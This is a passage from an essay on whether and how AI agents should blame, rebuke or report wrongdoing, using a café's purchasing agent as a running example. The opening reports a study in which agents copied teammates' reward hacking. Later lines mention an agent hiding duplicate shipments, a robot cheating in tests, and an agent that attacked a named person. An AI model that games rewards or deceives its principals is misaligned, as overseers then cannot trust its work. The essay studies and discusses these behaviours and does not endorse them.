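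An agent with a good record may also start cheating when others do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94 percent of those that saw an accepted cheat did so. On a new problem, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

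Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. An agent that denounces a cheat in front of other agents might therefore teach it to them. A label is much less than a moral objection, and a rebuke that explained what was wrong might work better. Even so, it would be safer to criticise the cheat without describing how it worked.

A hypocrite's complaint can still be correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) notes that "who are you to blame me?" can be a way to dodge criticism, and that Bell doubts that dismissing hypocrites is wise. Matthew King takes the retort mainly as a demand that critics attend to their own conduct first. That seems a sensible rule for agents. An agent that hides duplicate shipments should stop doing so before it condemns other people's dishonesty, but it can report a false listing in the meantime.

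### Whose business is it?

The wholesaler's agent lied directly to the café's agent, whose job is to deal with suppliers, so the lie is clearly the café agent's business. But the owner lost the money, so the owner's reaction matters. If the owner has accepted an apology, the café's agent has little reason to keep complaining.

Suppose a florist's agent on the same marketplace sees the exchange. It lost nothing, but it relies on honest listings like everyone else there, so it has some reason to object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that third parties should often temper their blame to match the victim's. There are exceptions, such as when a victim stays silent because they feel powerless. Maura Priest distinguishes blame on the victim's behalf, which the victim's forgiveness may rule out, from a more detached kind that can remain. By this reasoning, the florist's agent could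 say that the listing was false, but it shouldn't demand an apology to a café that has already forgiven the seller.

A victim has a stronger claim to complain than a third party but may not be a more effective critic. In Munoz and Nikiforakis's experiment, fines from victims provoked more retaliation than identical fines from third parties.

Agents also come across many things that are none of their business. An agent that searches its owner's inbox for an invoice might find evidence of an affair. The owner gave it access to the inbox for a purpose, and that purpose doesn't include judging the owner's marriage. The same goes for an agent that overhears two strangers' family quarrel while taking notes at a meeting. (Evidence of serious danger to someone is different, because protecting them doesn't depend on having standing to blame anyone.)

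### Can an agent hold others to account?

The objection from membership is roughly that an AI agent has no standing to blame people. On this view, to blame people is to demand that they answer for what they did, and critics who don't accept the same demand in return claim a higher status than the people they criticise. An AI agent can't accept it, because it has no money or reputation of its own to lose and its operator can replace it overnight.

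Whether an AI has the standing to blame anyone depends partly on its capacities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists reflection, deliberation, decision-making and self-determination among the capacities someone must have to be open to blame. Current agents do something that looks much like deliberating and deciding. Self-determination is more doubtful when an operator can rewrite an agent's values by editing a text file.

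Children are a problem for the objection. A six-year-old can fairly complain that her father broke his promise, and he can't dismiss the complaint by pointing out that she isn't fully responsible. If she can hold him accountable without being fully accountable herself, perhaps an AI agent can hold others accountable too. But the father wronged the child, and it is unclear whether anyone can wrong an AI agent. The child will also grow into a full member of the moral community, and nobody can promise that an agent will.

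A better reply is that somebody else can answer for the agent. *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (2020) holds that neither an AI nor a corporation is a moral agent, though a corporation consists of people who are. Yet a company can send a letter of complaint, because people must answer for the letter if it is unfair. The café's agent could have standing in the same way, provided it says whom it acts for and that person accepts responsibility. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, lacked such standing while its operator stayed anonymous.

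This arrangement could let people use their agents to avoid blame. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) offers some reassurance, since participants who blamed an AI system for a harmful decision also blamed its developers more. But the research concerned harm from algorithmic decisions, and people may react differently when an agent falsely accuses someone.

In the same research, participants who thought machines could be blamed at all blamed the AI as much as they blamed the people involved. Some seemed to regard machines as new members of the moral community. If membership depends on how people treat one another, agents may be acquiring it. But many people, including some of Starr and colleagues' readers, refuse to treat agents as members. People can also be wrong about who is a member, as they were when they put animals on trial.

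Some philosophers reject the idea of special standing. King doubts that there is a right to blame, and Daniela Dover doubts that some people have an authority to criticise that others lack. If they are right, nobody needs special standing to make a true criticism, and an agent's criticism should be judged by its accuracy and its effects.

### Is "I am appalled" a lie?

Whether an agent can blame anyone also depends on what blame is. According to Wallace, people who blame someone must feel something, such as resentment or indignation. George Sher disagrees, arguing that we can blame the emperor Nero for burning Rome without feeling anything about it. Others think the point of blame is to protest, which may not require any particular emotion. An agent that feels nothing could not blame anyone in Wallace's sense but might still protest.

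Nobody has established whether language models feel anything, so it is hard to say whether an agent that writes "I am appalled" is lying. A lie, in the usual sense, is a statement the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive. An agent that had good reason to think it felt nothing would be lying. An agent that has no good evidence either way is claiming to know something about itself that it doesn't know, and it would be making the same mistake if it wrote "I feel nothing about this".

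A writer adds "I am appalled" to give a complaint more force, and the force comes from the reader's belief that someone is upset. When an AI uses the phrase, it may be only a convention, like "we regret to inform you" in a letter from a bank, which deceives nobody because nobody reads it as evidence of sorrow. But once readers treated "I am appalled" as a formula from machines, it would no longer add force to the complaint, even though it would also no longer mislead them.

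The agent might instead be speaking for someone else. A lawyer can write "my client is appalled" if the client is. The café's agent can report that the owner is angry, but only if the owner has said so or plainly would be. If the owner knows nothing about the oat milk, the agent has invented the anger. Firms are a little different, since "the company condemns this" announces a position that people with authority have adopted rather than a feeling.

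An agent can avoid the problem by writing "that was wrong", which states a judgement without reporting an emotion. But leaving out the emotion may weaken the blame. The philosopher Gary Watson worried that accounts of blame as pure judgement make us sound like "moral clerks" who record faults from a distance, and Wallace argues that emotion changes what the judgement means to the person who hears it. For an agent that writes to strangers, that detachment may be appropriate. Anger would add force, but in people it also provokes retaliation.

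The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a view on which blame signals the critic's commitment to a norm. Angry words from an AI agent signal commitment only weakly, because they take no effort to produce.

### The Confucian case for robots that rebuke

All of these objections treat blame as an exchange between equals. In *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot* (2020), Qin Zhu, Tom Williams, Ryan Jackson and Ruchen Wen start from Confucian ethics instead and argue that a robot should be willing to rebuke people who ask it to do something wrong, even if this is impolite. Earlier experiments by Jackson and Williams suggested that a robot can weaken a norm by going along with a bad request. A robot that objects can help its human teammates reflect on their conduct and become better people. Zhu and colleagues also propose the ability to rebuke as one criterion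 for whether a machine is a moral agent.

In Confucian thought, people become good through their relationships, and each role carries duties. A minister owes a ruler obedience but also honest criticism, and the *Analects*, the collection of sayings attributed to Confucius, tells children to object gently when their parents do wrong. The right to criticise comes from the role, and the purpose of criticism is to improve the character of the person who receives it. An assistant could therefore have a duty to object to its owner's bluff, whatever it feels and whether or not the owner could hold it to account.

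This is the most direct answer to the objection from membership, but it depends on knowing the agent's role. A robot that works beside the same people for years might count as a teammate. A café's purchasing agent has a role in relation to its owner, but its only connection with the wholesaler's sales manager is a single deal. The company that builds the agent also chooses its role, and could make it a moral tutor to everyone.

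The tradition also expects critics to work on their own character. The *Analects* advises people to demand much of themselves and little of others. A robot without a character to improve has a weaker claim to correct other people's, and a robot that cheats in half its tests has hardly any claim. The tradition doesn't clearly favour harsh rebukes either, since another passage says to advise a friend tactfully and to stop if the friend won't listen.

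There is also little evidence that rebukes from machines improve anyone's character. Foote and colleagues' chatbots prompted some Reddit users to reflect but didn't measurably change users' behaviour. Defenders of the Confucian argument could reasonably reply that one short chat with a stranger is a poor test of an idea about long relationships, and nobody seems to have run a longer test.

### Whose norms does the agent apply?

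An agent with the standing to blame someone could still be enforcing a norm that person or agent doesn't share. Developers choose many of an agent's norms when they write rules for their models, and training adds others that nobody chose.

Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, compared the judgements of 21 models. Each model read short stories in which one person gave or refused another help, such as money or food, and had to call the potential helper good or bad. The models were also told whether the person in need had a good or bad reputation. The 43,200 stories used names from various cultures.

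Almost all the models agreed that it is good to help someone with a good reputation and bad to refuse, but they disagreed about people with bad reputations. Researchers who study reputation have named four possible rules, and Pires and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players judging each other by each rule.

| Rule | Helping someone with a bad reputation is | Refusing to help them is | Cooperation (0 to 1) |
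|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | bad | good | 0.96 |
| Simple standing | good | good | 0.75 |
| Image scoring | good | bad | 0.51 |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 0.24 |

Most models fell between image scoring and simple standing, and newer versions tended to be closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 followed no consistent rule.

Suppose the wholesaler has a reputation for lying and the café stops buying from it. Three agents could all have these facts right and still disagree about whom to criticise. An agent that uses image scoring would criticise the café, while one that uses simple standing would approve of it. One that uses stern judging would also approve of the café, but would criticise a bakery that kept buying.

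The table's figures, in which stern judging does best, assume that everyone agrees about each player's reputation. When the simulated players formed their own opinions, cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's rule fell almost to zero, probably because disagreements spread. If one buyer thinks the wholesaler is a liar and another doesn't, they will also disagree about whether the café was right to leave, and then about whoever stops trading with the café. Claude 3.5 Haiku's judgements, which were close to image scoring, produced only moderate cooperation, but it held up much better without shared reputations. A strict critic therefore needs a reliable shared record, which most places where agents meet don't have.

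More worryingly, nearly all the models judged people somewhat differently depending on the gender and cultural background their names suggested, and the subject of the story mattered even more. Short instructions also changed the models' rules, sometimes in opposite directions. When asked to imagine themselves in the judged person's position, Phi-4 became more lenient and Llama 3.1 8B became harsher. These models are old now, and current ones may be more consistent. But anyone who deploys an agent as a critic should check whether it judges the same act the same way when only the names change.

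One proposal is to fit the norms to the relationship. In *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms*, Reinecke, Earp and their colleagues (2025) start from research on what people expect of each other in different roles. Americans, for example, expect siblings to care a lot for each other and keep little track of who owes whom. They judge it worse to refuse a reasonable order from a boss than from someone without authority, and worse to neglect a friend's feelings than a stranger's. The researchers propose asking people what they expect when an AI acts as an assistant, tutor, colleague or companion, and then testing whether the answers predict which acts people condemn.

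Reinecke and Earp's team have proposed the research but not yet reported results. If it succeeds, it could help designers decide when criticism from an AI is appropriate. People might accept blunt correction from an AI tutor, and a complaint about a broken deal from a trading agent, but resent either from a companion. These expectations will probably differ between countries, as views on angry remarks and gossip do. The team also recognise that people's expectations don't settle what is right. People may expect a companion to take their side in every quarrel, for example, but that would be a poor reason to build one that does.

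People may not even want an adviser to protect them from blame. Earlier research suggested that the repairman in Starr and colleagues' runaway train story would attract less blame if he did nothing. But readers trusted both human and robot advisers more when they recommended switching the train, sacrificing one person to save four (4.7 out of 7, compared with 3.9). A dilemma about a mine is very different from a dispute over oat milk, but the result suggests that people don't simply want an agent to repeat the norms that suit its listener.

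If the marketplace has a rule against listing goods that aren't in stock, the café has a simpler solution. Its agent can cite the rule, which the wholesaler accepted when it joined, and say that it is writing for the café. The wholesaler can then dispute the facts without having to accept a machine's view of morality.

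## How could an agent disapprove in proportion to the offence?

Even if the café's agent has standing to complain, it can complain too harshly. It will usually do best to start with a question and become firmer only if the evidence gets stronger or the offender repeats the offence.

### Penalties that start small

In her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, Elinor Ostrom proposed eight principles common to long-lasting communities that shared a fishery, a forest or an irrigation system. Under the fifth, graduated sanctions, other users or officials who answer to them are likely to penalise rule-breakers according to the seriousness and context of the offence.

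The Dutch common of Exel had a rule like this in 1621. Anyone who kept too many sheep paid 6 stuivers a sheep for a first offence and double for a second, and the rule left the third penalty open. *Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021) reproduces the rule and notes that Ostrom cared less about the penalty itself than about it starting mild. A farmer who had merely miscounted would not lose much.

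*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) covers 91 studies that tested Ostrom's principles. For graduated sanctions, 36 cases had enough information to compare.

| | Managed the resource successfully | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated sanctions | 13 | 7 |
| No graduated sanctions | 4 | 12 |

Cases with graduated sanctions succeeded 65 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for cases without them. Who did the monitoring mattered more. Where the monitors were users or answered to users, 27 of 28 cases succeeded, compared with 2 of 10 where neither was true.

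The comparison can't show that starting with small penalties helped, because the cases without graduated sanctions may have had flat fines or no fines. Communities whose members get on well may also find it easier to run a careful system of penalties. In Maharashtra, India, three forest communities had graduated penalties on paper, but only the successful one applied them strictly. Cox and colleagues also cite research in western Zimbabwe, where villagers sharing water preferred negotiating to imposing penalties.

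De Moor and colleagues found less support in the records of 24 historical commons in the Netherlands, Spain and England. Fewer than half of the Dutch and Spanish rules carried a penalty, compared with 79 percent of the English ones. Graduated penalties were rare everywhere, at about 7 percent in the Netherlands, 1 percent in Spain and zero in England. They suggest that Dutch commoners needed fewer penalties because they made the rules themselves at regular meetings, while in England the manor court had more control.

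But the archives record only formal penalties. Nobody wrote it down when a neighbour complained in person about extra sheep, so these communities may have started with words more often than their rulebooks suggest. Some of them also penalised second-order free riders. In 1704, the common of Raalterwoold fined people 2 goudgulden for grazing sheep in the wrong place, and fined sworn members four times as much for failing to report it.

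*Strict or Graduated Punishment?* (Shimao and Nakamaru, 2013) found in simulations that strict punishment produced more cooperation than graduated punishment when the population was spatially structured, so mild penalties aren't always the best deterrent. An agent has stronger reasons than deterrence to start mildly, because it may have the facts wrong and a harsh message may start a feud.

### A formula for a fitting rebuke

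Ruchen Wen and Tom Williams tried to express proportionality mathematically in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*. Their model scores each thing a robot could say about an offence by its moral benefit minus its social cost.

The moral benefit comes from correcting people's beliefs about how serious the offence was. The social cost comes from what linguists call face threat. A rebuke makes the offender look bad in front of others and also seems to tell them what to do. Each observer, including the offender, adds this amount to the score:

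|*S* − *Sᵢ*| − |*S* − *Sᶜ*| − β|*S* − *Sᶜ*| − *Iᵢ* × *F*

*S* is the true severity of the offence, *Sᵢ* is how severe observer *i* thinks it is, and *Sᶜ* is the severity the rebuke conveys. The first two terms measure how much closer the rebuke could bring the observer to the truth. The third is a penalty for exaggerating or playing down the offence, and β is larger for a robot in a role that requires more honesty, such as teaching. *F* is the face threat, and *Iᵢ* is how much the offender cares about looking good to observer *i*.

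Suppose the wholesaler's sales manager made the false stock claim. The claim's true severity is 6 out of 10, but the manager thinks it is 2. The café's agent writes privately, with β at 0.5 and *I* at 1. These numbers are illustrative.

| Message | Severity conveyed | Correction | Dishonesty penalty | Face threat | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There may be a small mix-up" | 3 | 1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
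| "That claim was false, and it was wrong to make it" | 6 | 4 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| "You are a crook" | 9 | 1 | −1.5 | −5 | −5.5 |

If silence scores zero, only the plain message scores higher. The score changes if the agent copies in nine of the manager's colleagues. If they already know how serious the offence was, each adds 2 points of face threat and no benefit, and the score falls to −16. If they all underestimate it as the manager does, each adds a net 2 points to the score, which rises to 20. By the formula, the agent should then criticise publicly, which is worrying because onlookers easily pile on.

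Wen and Williams call the model naive and list several complications. Adding ten observers probably makes losing face hurt much more when there were two to begin with than when there were 102, so the harm shouldn't simply be summed over observers. But correcting this would make large audiences look even more attractive. The effect also depends on who is watching, since someone who has unknowingly broken the same norm may feel embarrassed too, and a victim may resent a robot that speaks for them.

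Some face threat may even help, for example by comforting the victim or making the lesson memorable. But if a designer gave these benefits too much weight, the robot might look for chances to shame people. Wen and Williams also worry about "norm policing", in which robots that call out violations become tools of surveillance.

The formula treats the severity of the offence as known and has no term for the chance that there was no offence. For agents like the café's, this is a more basic gap.

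### Five steps

An agent could match the strength of its response to the strength of its evidence. From mildest to strongest, it could ask about the act, state the norm, object to the act, decline to go on, or report the act to a responsible person.

| Step | What the café's agent might do | Evidence it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | "Your stock page shows no oat milk. Is it out of date?" | Something that doesn't add up | Delay, and time for a liar to hide the evidence |
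| State the norm | "Sellers here may list only goods they have in stock." | A rule that applies, and signs of a breach | Citing the wrong rule, or sounding condescending |
| Object to the act | "You took our deposit for goods you knew you didn't have. That was wrong." | Good evidence of the act and of what the seller knew | A false report, or retaliation |
| Decline to go on | Cancel the order and ask for the deposit back | A good reason not to rely on the seller | Losing a supplier over a mistake |
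| Report | Send the marketplace the messages and the stock page | Records that someone else can check | Serious harm to an innocent seller if nobody checks |

The agent doesn't have to take the steps in order. Declining can require less evidence than objecting, because it doesn't accuse anyone. A buyer, for example, may walk away from a deal that merely looks doubtful. If someone is in danger or money is about to be lost, the agent should go straight to a person who can act.

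Stating the norm seems to make punishment more effective. In the experiment in *Punish and Voice*, contributions to a shared pot averaged 9.9 when players could only send messages about the norm, 10.7 when they could only punish, and 14.5 when they could do both. After the experimenters removed these options, the averages were 5.1, 3.8 and 9.1. The evidence for the difference in the first set of averages is fairly weak (a gap that large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time), but it fits the other experiments in which fines worked better alongside talk.

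A repeat offence justifies a stronger first response, as at Exel. This works only if the agent keeps notes, since an agent with no memory will treat every lie as the first. A seller could also lie once to each of a hundred buyers and get only a gentle question from each. A marketplace could prevent this by keeping a record of upheld complaints, and could use reliability scores for accusers to decide which complaints to check first.

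Public shaming isn't on the list. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also bans using agents that run on Claude to shame, humiliate, bully or harass individuals.

### When is it worth speaking?

A simple rule of thumb, offered here only as an illustration, is to speak if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C* + *R*

where *p* is the chance that the violation is real, *B* the benefit of speaking if it is, *C* the harm of a false accusation, and *R* the expected cost of retaliation. Suppose *B* = 10, *C* = 20 and *R* = 2. At *p* = 0.8, the left side is 8 and the right side is 4 + 2 = 6, so the agent should speak. At *p* = 0.6, the left side is 6 and the right side is 8 + 2 = 10, so it should not. The dividing line is (*C* + *R*) / (*B* + *C*), or about 73 percent.

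Those figures suit an outright objection. Asking a question does less good if the violation is real, but also much less harm if it isn't. The next table gives each response its own made-up figures and shows the expected gain, *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* − *R*.

| Response | *B* | *C* | *R* | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.8 | *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
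| State the norm | 6 | 4 | 1 | −3 | 1 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Object | 10 | 20 | 2 | −16 | −4 | 2 | 6.5 |

With these figures, the agent should stay silent below 30 percent, ask between 30 and 70 percent, state the norm between 70 and 85 percent, and object only above 85 percent. At 80 percent, objecting is better than staying silent, but stating the norm is better still. An agent that checks only whether an objection would do more good than harm will therefore object too often.

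The benefit, *B*, is the hardest number to estimate. People often ignore criticism from machines, and if *B* falls from 10 to 2, an objection isn't worth making even when the agent is certain. An agent that considers only its owner's interests will set *C* too low, because the seller bears the harm of a false accusation.

### An agent deceived by another agent

Suppose the café's agent has seen only the stock page and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the wholesaler's agent lied. It asks for a delivery note for the forty cases. An honest seller could produce the note 80 percent of the time, and a dishonest seller might fake it 10 percent of the time. If no note arrives, the chance of a lie rises to about 87 percent, which is enough to justify an objection. If a note does arrive, the chance falls to about 16 percent and the agent should drop the matter.

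The café's agent then finds the record showing that the seller's agent had checked the page before it replied. That is strong evidence of a lie rather than carelessness. The café's agent can now say that the claim was false and that taking a deposit on it was wrong. It can cancel the order in the same message so that the café can buy oat milk from another supplier.

If the wholesaler refunds the deposit and corrects the page, the agent should tell its owner and stop there. If the wholesaler keeps the money or repeats the claim to the café, the agent should, with the owner's approval, send the marketplace the messages and the stock page. It should report what happened and leave out guesses about the wholesaler's character.

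### A user who wants fake reviews

Suppose the café's owner asks the agent for twenty five-star reviews. The owner may want it to tidy up comments that customers left on paper cards, or to invent customers. The agent can reply, "I can write up what real customers said. Do you have their comments?" The agent then states the norm while asking a question, without hinting that it would help with invented reviews.

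If the owner says to make up the reviews, the agent needs no more evidence. It should decline, explain in a sentence that readers would take the reviews for real customers' opinions, and offer to draft a card asking customers for honest ones. Anthropic's policy bans fake reviews as deceptive content, so an agent running on Claude would have to decline anyway.

Objecting further would add little, because the agent has already refused to write the reviews, and a lecture might send the owner to another assistant. If the owner asks whether everyone does this, the agent can say that it is wrong even if they do. The agent can refuse more briefly and firmly if the owner keeps rewording the request.

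It is less clear who should receive a report, because in a small café the owner is the person responsible. By refusing, the agent has avoided taking part in the harm, and one refused request is not enough reason to contact a review site. If a junior employee at a larger company makes the request, the agent could tell a manager, provided the company has set it up to do so and staff know about it. Secret reports would make people afraid to ask ordinary questions.

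### When people abuse the AI

Sometimes the AI is the target of the bad behaviour. A third of US chatbot users have sworn at or insulted their chatbots, according to a report covered in *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026). In August 2025, Anthropic gave its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models the ability to end conversations that remain abusive (Roth, *Claude AI will end ‘persistently harmful or abusive user interactions’*).

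Claude can end a conversation, but Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, explains that it should do so only as a last resort, after several refusals and attempts to redirect the user have failed, and not if the user seems at risk of harming themselves or someone else. Anthropic presented the feature as exploratory work on its models' possible welfare. In tests, Opus 4 had shown what looked like distress at abusive requests and tended to end such conversations when it could.

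In October 2026, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) added a rule, effective November 12, against "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The company told users that the rule covers only extreme, repeated cruelty with no discernible purpose, not ordinary frustration, pushback, dark fiction or testing (CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*). Someone who swears at Claude for breaking their code therefore doesn't violate it.

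Claude's ability to leave is the main means of enforcement, as Sood (2026) notes in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*. But the policy also allows Anthropic to warn, limit, suspend or cut off anyone it suspects of breaking its rules.

Critics have attacked the rule's purpose and vagueness. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) reports warnings that the rule encourages people to treat machines as though they had feelings, and raises the question of how Anthropic will judge borderline cases. Others object to a company telling customers how to use a product they have paid for (CubicleZombie, 2026, in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude*).

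Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that Anthropic's reasoning is circular. Goa reports that he thinks the company trains Claude on a document that calls Claude's moral status uncertain, and so trains it to behave as if it might have moral status. He also fears that an AI that believes it has rights may be impossible to control.

The circularity is a good reason to distrust what Claude says about itself. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6, it put the chance that it was conscious at 15 to 20 percent, but a model trained differently might have given another number. But this doesn't show that there is nothing to protect, and Suleyman is more confident than the evidence allows when he claims that AI systems feel nothing.

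The rule could be worth having even if Claude feels nothing, because people who are cruel to a chatbot might become crueller to each other. There is little evidence for this, since Harrell and Traeger's experiments on such spillovers were about cooperation, not abuse.

Ending a conversation is easier to defend than closing an account. A novelist or tester who hasn't explained their purpose loses one conversation if Claude misjudges them, but losing an account may mean losing a tool they need for work. Anthropic should therefore require much better evidence before closing an account, and let a person review the decision. Goa points out that Anthropic has published no figures on how often Claude ends conversations. Outsiders would need those figures, and some estimate of how many of the endings were mistakes, to judge whether the feature is proportionate.

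An agent might also leave a conversation to avoid criticism it deserves. A customer who has been angry for an hour about a lost deposit may be rude and still be right. Anthropic's exemption for frustration and pushback should protect that customer, but only if Claude can distinguish an angry complaint from purposeless cruelty.

If the wholesaler's sales manager starts swearing at the café's agent, the agent can answer the complaint and ignore the insults. If the manager then sends only insults, the agent can say it will stop replying, without pretending to be hurt, and tell the manager how to reach the owner.
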